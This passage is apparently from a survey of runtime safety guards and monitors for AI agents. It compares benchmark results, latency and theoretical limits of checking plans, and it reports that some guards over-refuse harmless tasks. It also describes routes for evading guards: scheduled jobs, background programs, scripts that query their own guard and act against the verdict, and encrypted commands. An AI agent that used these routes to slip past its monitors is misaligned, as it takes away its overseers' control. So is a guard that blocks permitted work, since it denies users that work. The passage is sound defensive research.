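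A check took 25 milliseconds on average, which is within the range of the rule engines. The same team ran SafePred on four benchmarks for comparison. The error rates below are per session, so one wrongful block makes a harmless session a false positive.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: time per check | Miss rate | False positive rate | SafePred: time per check | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
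| SafetyDrift | 27 ms | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.7 s | 63.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 34 ms | 23.1% | 29.4% | 8.0 s | 66.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 23 ms | 25.8% | 13.6% | 7.3 s | 62.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 16 ms | 22.8% | 9.8% | 19.4 s | 85.3% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, the benchmark built around harm that accumulates over many steps. It intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of harmful sessions, by an average of 3.6 steps. But SafetyDrift is the only benchmark that Lin, Yu and colleagues used for training and setting the thresholds. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a very small test set.

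On unfamiliar benchmarks, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the harmful sessions. On AgentDojo, it also stopped nearly three in ten harmless sessions. AgentDoG-1.5, a reactive guard, caught almost the same share of attacks there but stopped 19.6% of harmless sessions, and it took 1.2 seconds per check.

The team also attached each guard to a working agent, built on GPT-5.1, for 48 harmful and 52 harmless cases:

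| Guard | Harmful cases handled safely | Harmless cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| TS-Guard (reactive) | 32 of 48 | 47 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

When DreamGuard scored the current summary instead of predicting consequences, its false positive rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while its miss rate stayed about the same. This is better evidence that prediction helps than DreamGuard's three-case lead over the best reactive guard.

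DreamGuard's speed has a price. It outputs scores, so it cannot explain what would go wrong or suggest a safer action, as SafePred does.

### Errors that accumulate

Each step of a forecast starts from the previous prediction, so one mistake can make all the later steps wrong. Mei and colleagues asked three language models from 2024 and 2025 to pick the true next screen from two options, and they were right 77% to 86% of the time. If each prediction in a chain were correct 86% of the time and the errors were independent, a three-step forecast would be entirely right 64% of the time and a ten-step forecast 22%. When the models wrote a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched how the software worked. The performance of an agent that used unaided forecasts improved up to two steps of lookahead and then declined.

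This seriously weakens the case for simulation, because the harms that justify it lie in later steps, where forecasts are least reliable. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Seven models predicted which steps in recorded sessions would be risky, and several caught far fewer when they had to look beyond the next action. Overall accuracy often stayed high because most steps are harmless. If 5% of steps are risky, a model that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time but misses every risky step.

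One way to reduce prediction errors is to give the world model better information. When Mei and colleagues retrieved tutorials for the software, the share of plans that matched the software rose to between 85% and 95%, and lookahead remained useful for about three steps. Training on records of a particular environment also helps. Li and colleagues report that models trained this way predict the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text simulations such as ALFWorld. At that rate, they would predict ten steps in a row correctly about 90% of the time. Accuracy is much lower in open-ended settings such as a shopping site. If the environment is itself a program, a developer can run a copy of it and avoid prediction errors almost entirely.

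A guard can also make a new forecast after every real action. Each forecast then starts from the true state, so errors accumulate only over the lookahead, not the whole task. This does not help if the first step is irreversible.

Missing information remains a problem at any depth. Li and colleagues cite a study in which language models simulated company systems and often missed side effects that spread through parts the agent could not observe. The deleted image folder is a small example of this.

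### Correct predictions that do not help

An accurate forecast prevents harm only if the agent responds to it sensibly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on games, navigation and robot tasks. They removed prediction error by giving agents an exact copy of their environment to try actions in. With the copy, six models did worse on average, one did the same, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one or two percentage points.

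Making the agents simulate before every action lowered success further. Agents that ran more simulations tended to fail more often, because many kept replanning without acting and others misread the results. These models are more than a year old, but the small gain for GPT-5 suggests a strong model does not automatically use a simulator well.

Qian and colleagues propose training agents to decide when to simulate, and having them compare several possible actions instead of seeking confirmation for one. They also suggest separate components for choosing what to simulate and interpreting the result. Lu and colleagues built an agent with a fixed procedure of this kind, and it performed far better than the plain agent. With a guard, the agent likewise doesn't decide when to simulate.

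Zhao and colleagues tested whether this is enough for safety. In one set-up, four agents had the option of consulting a world model. In another, a guard used the same kind of prediction as SafePred and blocked any action with a bad forecast. On office-style digital tasks, the guard raised all four agents' scores for respecting safety boundaries by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, while optional access to the world model lowered the score for two of them. On simulated household tasks, however, the guard increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one agent, from 20% to 33%, and reduced it for the other three.

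The guard multiplied token use by 6.3 on the digital tasks and by 3.2 on the household tasks. Both increases are much larger than the 86% that Chen and colleagues measured for SafePred. Every rejected action requires another proposal and another forecast, so the total depends heavily on how often the guard rejects actions.

Zhao and colleagues then changed what the guard told one of the agents, Qwen3.5-27B, on the digital tasks:

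| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in place of predictions | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With inverted predictions, the agent got almost nothing done and so had few chances to break a rule, which explains its high safety score. Inactivity explains the result with irrelevant text less well, because the agent still completed most of its work and scored higher on safety than with real predictions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent and making it reconsider, which a guard could do without a world model. The agent did complete more work with real predictions.

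The sandbox results were true by construction, but using them worked no better than using the model's forecasts. Each result covered only one action, and the agent still broke rules later in the task. Another 2026 guard, JANUS, addresses part of this problem by training the forecast and the safety verdict together, which rewards forecasts that improve the verdict.

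## Do the worst-case results apply to real agents?

The coNP-completeness proofs show that some plans are very hard to check unless P equals NP, but not that an agent will ever propose one. Beckers and colleagues expected the complexity of their own definition of harm to cause little trouble in practice, but they gave reasons rather than measurements. A few measurements exist for the do-no-harm principle.

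### Do-no-harm on a Sokoban board

In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) added do-no-harm checking to a planning program called Fast Downward and tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger's version has two possible harms. The player can kill a cat by stepping onto its square or pushing a crate there, and a train that passes at a fixed time crashes if a crate is on the track.

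In the simplest set-up, the planner searched as usual and checked only plans that reached the goal. If a plan was impermissible, the planner rejected it and kept searching. The ranges below cover two ways of guiding the search.

| Puzzle | Actions in the accepted plan | Harm at the end | Time without the check | Time with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | 0.001–0.006 s | 0.002–0.010 s |
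| 2 | 9 | unavoidable train crash | 0.001 s | 0.035–0.040 s |
| 3 | 22 | none | 0.001–0.003 s | 0.22–0.63 s |
| 4 | 22 | unavoidable train crash | 0.001–0.003 s | 809–851 s |

Without the check, the planner found shorter plans that killed the cat or crashed the train.

Puzzle 4 is puzzle 3 with an unavoidable train crash added. In puzzle 3, the accepted plan ends without harm, so the checker needs only one simulation to clear it. In puzzle 4, every plan ends with the crash, so the checker has to confirm that omitting actions from the plan would not have prevented it. It simulates all $2^{22}$ sub-plans, about 4.2 million, at roughly 0.2 milliseconds each. At that speed, checking a plan of 30 actions would take about two and a half days, and checking one of 40 actions would take about seven years.

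Rejecting plans was quick. In one run on puzzle 4, the checker examined 4,674 candidate plans and rejected all but one. It could usually stop at the first sub-plan it tried, the empty one, because a player who does nothing doesn't kill the cat. Benninger also tried checking every intermediate state during the search. All three versions exceeded the one-hour limit on puzzle 4, but a guard that receives a finished plan doesn't need to do this.

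Four small puzzles are weak evidence, and the way Benninger described the actions may have led the checker to approve some impermissible plans. Each move named its squares, as in "move right from square 1 to square 2". If the checker leaves out one move, the player is no longer on the square where the next move starts, so the checker skips that move too and may miss a sub-plan that avoids the harm. The planner handled one such case correctly with a general "move right" action. But preparing a small puzzle this way took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, so Benninger did not use the general action for the measurements.

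### What makes a plan hard to check

Benninger's checker tried every sub-plan, although most did not need checking. In puzzle 4, the train crashes at the first time step, so at least 20 of the player's 22 actions come too late to affect the crash. A checker that discarded those actions first would have had only a few sub-plans left to try.

This shortcut works for other plans too. Do-no-harm applies to each harm separately, so the checker can ignore every action that cannot affect that harm, directly or through other actions. If an agent runs 50 commands and only six could affect whether thesis.tex is lost, the checker needs 64 simulations instead of $2^{50}$.

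Benninger also suggests merging sub-plans that lead to the same state to reduce the computation. After each action, the checker would keep only the distinct states reachable through some choice of omissions. On a board with 20 free squares, one player and two crates, the pieces have at most 6,840 arrangements, however long the plan is.

Both shortcuts fail only if many of a plan's actions affect the same harm and omitting different actions leads to many different states. The 3SAT construction has both features by design. I suspect ordinary computer work rarely does, because most commands change only a few files. A software release comes closer, since a script may publish or withdraw a version depending on dozens of test results.

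For such plans, a checker could encode the choice of omissions as a satisfiability problem and give it to a solver. When a combination fails, modern solvers identify a few choices that together caused the failure and rule out every other combination that contains them. This often makes them fast in practice, but Benninger did not test a solver.

### Refusing when in doubt

A guard that has no time to search can use an inexact check. The crudest one, rejecting every plan that ends in a harm, would leave no plan to approve in puzzle 4. Benninger used a quick count of harms only to guide the search and kept the exact check at the end, and puzzle 4 still took more than 12 minutes.

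A less crude check goes through the plan once and labels each fact certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Whatever an action would change becomes uncertain, because the agent might have left that action out. Outside events happen whether or not the agent acts. The guard approves the plan if every harm present at the end is certain, because leaving out actions could not have prevented those harms.

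In the thesis.tex example, the agent deletes the file at 11 p.m. from a disk that a scheduled job will wipe at midnight. After the deletion step, the guard labels the file's presence uncertain. After the wipe, the file is certainly gone, so the guard correctly approves the plan. The check takes about as long as an ordinary simulation.

This guard makes mistakes because it treats facts separately. Suppose an agent turns on a switch and then runs two tests, one that passes only if the switch is on and one that passes only if it is off. A final action makes a backup if both tests have passed. The tests can never both pass, so the agent did not cause the lack of a backup. But the guard labels each test's result uncertain, treats a backup as possible, and rejects a harmless plan.

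A cleverer check would refuse fewer harmless plans, but it would still refuse some. A polynomial-time check that approved every permissible plan and no impermissible ones would solve a coNP-complete problem, which would mean that P equals NP.

### Shields computed in advance

Designers can also do the heavy computation before deployment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield is a guard with a precomputed table of the safe actions in every state.

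One of their agents controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, so if the agent opens it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, the tank may reach its limit before the agent is allowed to close the valve. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above that level.

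To compute the shield, a program needs the safety rules and a simplified model of the tank. It treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment:

1. Start with all the states that break no rule.
2. Remove any state in which some behaviour of the environment would leave the agent with no action that stays inside the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield then permits only actions that are sure to keep the system inside the final set. The tank game has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed its shield in less than a second. Shields for two small grid worlds and a simulated car took between 0.6 and 2 seconds to compute. During a run, the shield only looks up the current state, like the automata that enforce rules about order.

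Solving such a game takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that this limits precomputed shields to small environments. Designers can use a coarser model with fewer states, but the shield may then forbid safe actions.

Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the shield during the run. While the agent carries out one decision, their program calculates the risk of each option at the next decision, looking a fixed number of steps ahead. They can't guarantee that the calculation will finish in time, so the method suits only agents that can wait.

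Rules that change during a run cause a similar problem. Twenty optional rules have more than a million combinations, and preparing for all of them would require a shield for each. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), Corsi, Mallik and colleagues compute one shield per rule and combine the relevant ones when needed. They tested this on a robot that discovered obstacles as it moved. Preparation took a few minutes, and each step took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield at every step was up to five times slower.

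### A probability table for language-model agents

A shield requires a model of the environment, which designers of language-model agents often lack. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; previously called Pro2Guard) estimates a model from recordings of the agent at work. In one example, a household agent must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long. ProbGuard reduces each moment to three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.

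The researchers recorded 30 runs of each task and counted how often each combination of facts was followed by each of the others. In the stove example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. A program called PRISM uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state. If the probability falls below a threshold, the guard warns or stops the agent.

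This calculation took 430 milliseconds per decision. When the team did it in advance for every state, the delay fell to between 5 and 8 milliseconds for the smallest models, 28 milliseconds for models with 16 states and less than 50 for those with 32. In a driving simulator, the delay was about 100 milliseconds.

Thirty-two states can describe only five yes-or-no facts, and each further fact can double the number of states. If the delay grew in proportion, ten facts would delay each decision by up to 1.6 seconds. Precomputation also depends on having enough recordings. To be 95% sure that the estimated probability of staying safe was within 0.1 of the true value, the team would have needed 185 to 1,016 recordings for each driving model, far more than the 30 they used.

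A programmer can pick out the few facts that matter for a stove, but this is much harder for an agent that can run any shell command.

### Agents that run programs

The methods described so far assume that the guard has a description of what each action does. But a coding agent can write and run a script, and the guard then has to predict what the unfamiliar program will do.

A script could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and delete thesis.tex if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The script is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving it harmless would prove the conjecture. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of this kind and describes the conjecture as an open problem.

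*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people. The proof uses the halting problem, which is the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful, so the second does harm if and only if the first stops. An algorithm that recognised every harmful program would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can.

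A more direct argument starts with a guard that always gives a verdict. A programmer can write a script that runs this guard on the script's own code, deletes the thesis if the guard approves the script, and does nothing if the guard rejects it. Whichever verdict the guard gives on this script is wrong.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that the difficulty remains even if the agent is very simple. Its example agent runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program means predicting whether the first program finishes.

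These results rule out a guard that judges every program correctly, but a guard can still judge many of them correctly. It can confirm that a script is harmful by running it in an isolated copy of the machine until the harm occurs. It can approve a script that is easy to prove harmless, such as one that only sums a fixed list of numbers and prints the total. Pérez-Acle shows that a guard does not need a verdict on every program in between, only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

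Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs may not resemble the scripts agents write, but an agent is unlikely to write a script that runs its own guard and then does the opposite of what the guard predicted unless someone wants it to.

### Programs that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that developers can build AI systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so a checker could in principle run it on every possible input. But an input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible values. For 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues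 acknowledge that checking every input is intractable.

They therefore recommend judging each output as the system produces it and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default, which amounts to adding a guard. The designer must still define what is acceptable, which they call the main difficulty in practice.

The restriction has to include the tools as well as the language model, for example through a time limit on every command. Even if the model finishes every reply, a command in the reply may run forever, and Franco and Gershenson's proof already covers agents whose model always answers.

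With a time limit, the question becomes decidable, because the guard can run a script in an exact copy of the machine until it finishes or reaches the limit, and then inspect the result. But Pérez-Acle proves that any guard that is always right must use nearly the whole time limit on some scripts. The proof uses another script that runs the guard on its own code. Suppose scripts may run for ten minutes and the guard always answers within one. The script then has at least nine minutes to do the opposite of what the guard predicted.

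Running a script once in a copy roughly doubles the time the command takes, if the copy is already available. The check takes much longer if the guard also has to allow for every reply a website or user might give. Ten yes-or-no replies, for example, require up to 1,024 runs. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking an agent is PSPACE-complete, and therefore as hard as finding a plan, even when the agent's context, running time and the values it handles are limited.

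Accepting a small risk of error can reduce the time needed for checking. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a randomised checker can verify safety over a limited number of steps in polynomial time. The guarantee is statistical, so the checker may miss very rare harms.

### What a fixed budget means for a language-model judge

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex give a verdict after a limited amount of computation, however complicated the plan is. This makes the delay predictable, but it does not make it easier to determine whether a plan would have harmful consequences.

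The computation a language model needs per token grows only polynomially with the length of its input, and developers limit how many tokens it may produce. Its total computation is therefore polynomial in the length of the plan. If such a judge applied the do-no-harm principle correctly to every plan, it would solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, which is possible only if P equals NP. Otherwise, the judge must wrongly approve or refuse some plans. Better training can reduce these errors but cannot eliminate them for plans of every length.

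This argument applies only as plans grow longer without limit. Any particular model has a maximum input size, and the argument does not show how many mistakes the model makes below that size. Developers could also train a new, larger model for each plan length. In that case, the argument rules out perfect judges only if polynomial-size circuits cannot solve NP-complete problems, a somewhat stronger conjecture that most complexity theorists also accept.

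*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about an agent's policy, the way it chooses actions in every situation. Verifying that a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, and allowing a small enough error rate does not make it easier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites further proofs that filters on a model's inputs and outputs face computational barriers.

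Only measurement can show how often a judge meets a plan that is too hard for it. The errors developers have analysed so far mostly have other causes. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misreading what the user had permitted, and guards that predict consequences often lack information about the system. A developer could measure how many errors come from hard plans by running a slow, exact checker overnight on recorded plans whose actions have known effects, and comparing its verdicts with the judge's.

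Hard cases will be more common if someone creates them on purpose. *The Alignment Trap* describes a policy with a cryptographic backdoor, where verifying safety is as hard as breaking the cryptography. An attacker could similarly write a script containing an encrypted command to delete thesis.tex, which the script decrypts only when it receives a secret password. A judge could not tell from the text what the encrypted part does, but it could reject any script it cannot fully read. That would also block some legitimate software, such as compressed or encrypted installers.

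## How much delay more thorough checking adds

Most of the timings so far come from designers who measured their own guards on their own machines. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, from October, allows a fairer comparison because Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the AgentSpec team) ran six guards on the same agent and tasks.

### Six guards on one household agent

The agent is a simulated household robot that uses GPT-4o to turn an instruction into a sequence of basic actions. Wang and colleagues gave it 300 harmless tasks and 300 unsafe ones covering ten kinds of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. The unsafe instructions came in five adversarial versions, and the miss and harm rates below are averages over all five. Harm counted only if it happened in the simulator. Where the benchmark specified a harmful end state, a program compared it with the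 objects' final state. For the other tasks, GPT-4o judged the robot's actions.

The guards work in quite different ways:

- AgentSpec matches each action against written rules.
- Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are single models that classify either the request or the whole plan. The team tested each with and without the robot's camera image, which makes eight versions in total.
- RoboGuard has a language model turn general safety rules into temporal logic for the particular room. It then checks the plan against them and makes the agent replan if the plan fails.
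- MADRA has several language-model agents debate whether the request is safe.
- RoboSafe has a language model reason about every action just before it runs.

| Guard | Guard time per harmless task | Latency ratio | Miss rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | – | 47.74% |
| AgentSpec | 0.00 s | 1.03 | 80.47% | 35.55% |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard, eight versions | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 | 33–66% | 20–34% |
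| RoboGuard | 7.59 s | 2.77 | 82.05% | 23.85% |
| MADRA | 9.72 s | 2.67 | 22.08% | 13.41% |
| RoboSafe | 22.81 s | 4.45 | 7.24% | 5.75% |

The slower guards mostly prevented more harm, but RoboGuard breaks the pattern. It took more than ten times as long as any single-model guard, yet more harm occurred with it than with the text-only versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard, whose harm rates were between 19.6% and 21.2%. (RoboGuard's harm rate is far below its miss rate. Wang and colleagues credit its replanning, which can lead the agent to a harmless plan without ending the task.)

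RoboSafe had a low harm rate, but it also blocked 91% of the harmless tasks. The agent completed only 11.33% of them, compared with 64.77% without a guard. A guard that refused every task would reduce the harm rate to zero with almost no delay, so these results don't show that 22.81 seconds of reasoning were necessary to achieve a low harm rate. AgentSpec blocked only 3.36% of the harmless tasks, and the agent completed 63.76% of them, but the guard also let most of the unsafe tasks through.

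Running Llama Guard on only the text of the request gave the best trade-off. It reduced the harm rate from 47.74% to 20.10%, took well under a second and blocked 2.68% of the harmless tasks.

AgentSpec, RoboGuard and RoboSafe all enforce rules, but two of them also call a language model, which accounts for the difference in their running times. Sapien showed the same imbalance.

The latency ratios include blocked tasks, which can end early. This probably explains why one version of EMBGuard has a ratio of 0.96, and RoboSafe's 4.45 may therefore understate the delay on tasks it allows to finish.

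A ratio also depends on how long the task takes without a guard. MADRA checks once per task. Its check took 9.72 seconds and produced a ratio of 2.67, so the unguarded robot probably needed about six seconds. In a ten-minute task, a check of that length would add 1.6%. RoboSafe checks each action, so its relative delay would not shrink in this way if the longer task also contained more actions.

When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model, RoboSafe's ratio rose to 20.40, RoboGuard's to 15.05 and MADRA's to 4.70. The slow guards also protected less, with harm rates of 15.07% for RoboSafe and 24.60% for MADRA. EMBGuard, which reads only the request, had a harm rate of 17.47% with a single model call.

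Giving a guard more information did not reliably help. Adding the camera image to Llama Guard's check of the plan raised the harm rate from 21.18% to 34.11%, but reduced wrongful blocks from 21.67% to 11.71%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household objects in the image distract the model from the danger in the text.

### Guards for agents that use software tools

Three other guards from 2026 check each action of an agent that uses software tools. All use fairly small language models but generate different amounts of text before the action can run.

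In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with four billion parameters on matched sessions that are identical up to one risky step and then continue either safely or unsafely, so the model has to judge an action by its context rather than by the tool's name. On AgentDojo, a check took 0.6 seconds and an average task needed 4.22 checks, which added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

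On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable environments, the share of successful attacks fell only from 21.2% to 9.3%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 73.3% to 66.7%.

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard that can run an action, refuse it or ask the user. The guard took 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent, built on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3 took only 0.15 seconds on the same type of graphics processor because it wrote just a verdict, about three tokens long. Safety Sentry's output averaged 78 tokens and also included a reason and, where needed, a question for the user.

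The 1.57 seconds do not include the time the user takes to answer questions. In the main test, Safety Sentry asked the user about 5.05% of the actions it should have run without asking. At that rate, a harmless task of 50 actions would produce two or three needless questions. If the user took 30 seconds to answer each one, the questions would add about 76 seconds, nearly as much as the checks themselves. A developer can reduce the number of questions by lowering a threshold, but Safety Sentry then runs more actions that it should have asked about.

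*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, in which a guard can allow an action, refuse it, or send it back to the agent with advice. The guard writes a five-part analysis of the user's intent and the proposed action. If it sends the action back, the agent revises its plan and the guard checks it again, up to three times. This raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the slowest step took 27.54 seconds.

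The guard asked for a change in 1,885 of 12,075 checks, and 93.4% of those cases were settled after one more round, so most of the extra five seconds probably went into writing the analysis. With this checking, attack success averaged over four agent models fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and completion of the user's original task under attack rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

The table below collects these timings. The latency ratios are calculated from the reported times, and the last column is the added time per check multiplied by 50.

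| Guard | Agent's time without the guard | Added time | Latency ratio | Over 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.75 s per step | 0.15 s per step | 1.04 | 8 s |
| StepGuard | about 32 s per task | 2.53 s per task | 1.08 | 30 s |
| Safety Sentry | 3.75 s per step | 1.57 s per step | 1.42 | 79 s |
| TRIAD | 1.88 s per step | 5.10 s per step | 3.71 | 255 s |

The ratios make the guards look further apart than they are. TRIAD's baseline of 1.88 seconds covers only the time the agent's model needs to propose an action, and Sun and colleagues ran that model with its reasoning mode off. If Safety Sentry added its 1.57 seconds to such a step, its ratio would be 1.84 instead of 1.42. In a ten-minute task of 50 actions, an average of 12 seconds per action, Safety Sentry's ratio would be 1.13 and TRIAD's about 1.4.

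Hardware and serving software also distort the comparison. StepGuard and Safety Sentry both have four billion parameters, but StepGuard generated 196 tokens in 0.6 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per token, while Safety Sentry took about 20 milliseconds per token. If both ran at the same speed, they would change places in the table. Safety Sentry's answer would take roughly a quarter of a second at StepGuard's speed, and StepGuard's would take nearly four seconds at Safety Sentry's.

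The measured delay also depends on the test tasks. Sun and colleagues timed TRIAD on a benchmark of attacks. Ordinary work should trigger fewer requests for revision than attacks do, so the average delay would be somewhat shorter.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, and they give little evidence that slower guards are more accurate. Zheng and colleagues ran three guards with the same serving settings. ShieldAgent took 0.9 seconds per check and wrote the most text, but it correctly classified only 65.2% of the individual tool calls in a test based on AgentDojo. TS-Guard took about as long and got 91.7% right, while StepGuard took two thirds as long and got 95.7% right.

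Llama Guard scored 73.0% on that test, but on another test, which used openly harmful requests, it scored 82.2% and StepGuard scored 73.8%. The kinds of harm a guard is trained to recognise seem to affect its score more than the length of its output does.

Sun and colleagues also switched on the reasoning mode of the untrained model that TRIAD's guard is based on. The extra reasoning tokens mainly made the guard more cautious. The agent refused 98.3% of harmful tasks instead of 97.7%, but it also refused 42.6% of harmless ones instead of 36.9%.

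### Request, plan, action or reply

A developer can also reduce the delay by checking at fewer points. Wang and colleagues timed the runs that a guard blocked on the unsafe household tasks, as a percentage of the unguarded agent's time on the same tasks. The ranges cover the five versions of the instructions. The two single-model guards read only text in these runs.

| Guard | What it checks | Time until the task ended |
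|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | request | 2–6% |
| EMBGuard | request | 6–24% |
| Llama Guard | whole plan | 30–88% |
| EMBGuard | whole plan | 36–155% |
| AgentSpec | each action | 51–115% |
| RoboSafe | each action | 86–261% |

A guard that checks the request can stop a task before the agent starts planning. One that checks the plan must wait until the plan is finished, and one that checks each action may not stop the task until the agent has already carried out several actions. RoboGuard took the longest to stop a task, at up to 381%, because the agent had to plan again after each rejected plan.

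Checking the plan instead of the request did not make Llama Guard safer in this test. The harm rate was 21.18%, compared with 20.10% for checking the request, and Llama Guard wrongly blocked eight times as many harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues think it blocked more of them because a detailed list of actions contains verbs that look dangerous out of context.

However, the benchmark favours early checks, because every unsafe task began with an instruction to do something harmful. A guard that checked only the request would approve the harmless request in the disk example. It would also miss any harm caused by something the agent read later, such as a web page containing an attacker's instructions.

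A check of the whole plan misses harms that depend on how the plan turns out. For example, an agent may plan to copy thesis.tex to tape and then delete the original. If the tape is full, the copy fails but the deletion still runs. The plan looked safe when the guard approved it, so the agent needs another check, or at least a fixed rule to stop when a step fails.

Checking each action lets the guard use the actual state of the machine, including whether the copy succeeded. But a guard without a record of the session would miss harm spread over several steps, as in the earlier case of the public link. Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage. If an agent takes a website offline to update it and the guard then blocks the update, the site stays offline until someone intervenes. A check of the whole plan could have prevented the agent from starting.

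The latest possible check comes just before the agent's final reply. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this timing in *AgentDoG 1.5* because some tasks need hundreds of tool calls, and a check after each one would noticeably slow the agent. The agent frameworks they surveyed differ in where developers can insert checks, but the widely used ones all allow one just before the reply. Their guard collects the whole session while the agent works, then releases or blocks the reply.

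One such check can take several seconds. The larger version of the guard, with four billion parameters, wrote between 377 and 493 tokens on average, which takes about 8 to 10 seconds at its measured speed. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, took about 5 seconds. In the DreamGuard tests, AgentDoG-1.5 took only 1.2 seconds per check, which again shows that the time depends heavily on the set-up. A ten-second check takes as long as six or seven checks by Safety Sentry. The late check therefore saves time on a task of 50 actions, but it may be slower than checking each call for an agent that makes only four tool calls.

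| Benchmark | Unsafe replies without a guard | With the larger AgentDoG 1.5 | With Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| AgentHazard | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

On ClawSafety and CIK-Bench, Llama Guard did about as well in roughly a tenth of a second or less. On AgentHazard, where the danger was replies revealing hidden instructions and other internal information, Llama Guard stopped nothing. Liu and colleagues do not report how many harmless replies either guard blocked in this test.

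More importantly, Liu and colleagues included only cases in which stopping the reply could still prevent the harm. They left out many of CIK-Bench's original attacks because those attacks did their damage before the reply, through actions outside the conversation. A check before the reply would stop an agent from sending the user a confidential document, but would come too late to protect thesis.tex. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend also checking selected tool calls, restricting permissions and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

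Such a combination could take much less time than reviewing every action. If a guard as fast as Safety Sentry reviewed 7.2% of the actions, the share in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviews would take about 6 seconds in a task of 50 actions. A late check of 10 seconds would bring the total to 16 seconds, compared with 79 for reviewing all 50.

### Actions that never reach the guard

A guard can appear fast simply because many actions bypass it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) identifies 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. For example, the agent's software may edit a file itself, start another program, open a network connection, call a remote tool server, or schedule a job for later. The paper then works out which of these routes a guard can check from each of seven positions, and for comparison includes an eighth design with no guard.

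Companies often place the guard in a gateway, a program that relays requests between the agent and its tool servers. In the simplest version, the gateway checks only calls to remote tool servers. Local commands and direct file edits don't pass through it, so for these it adds no delay and no protection. A stricter setup also sends calls to local tool servers through the gateway and blocks direct network connections.

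A guard built into the agent's own software can check every tool call the software makes, but it misses some of what happens afterwards. For example, if the agent schedules a job to delete thesis.tex at midnight, the guard can inspect the command that creates the job, but a different program carries out the deletion and no guard checks it. Programs that keep running in the background after a tool call has finished cause a similar problem.

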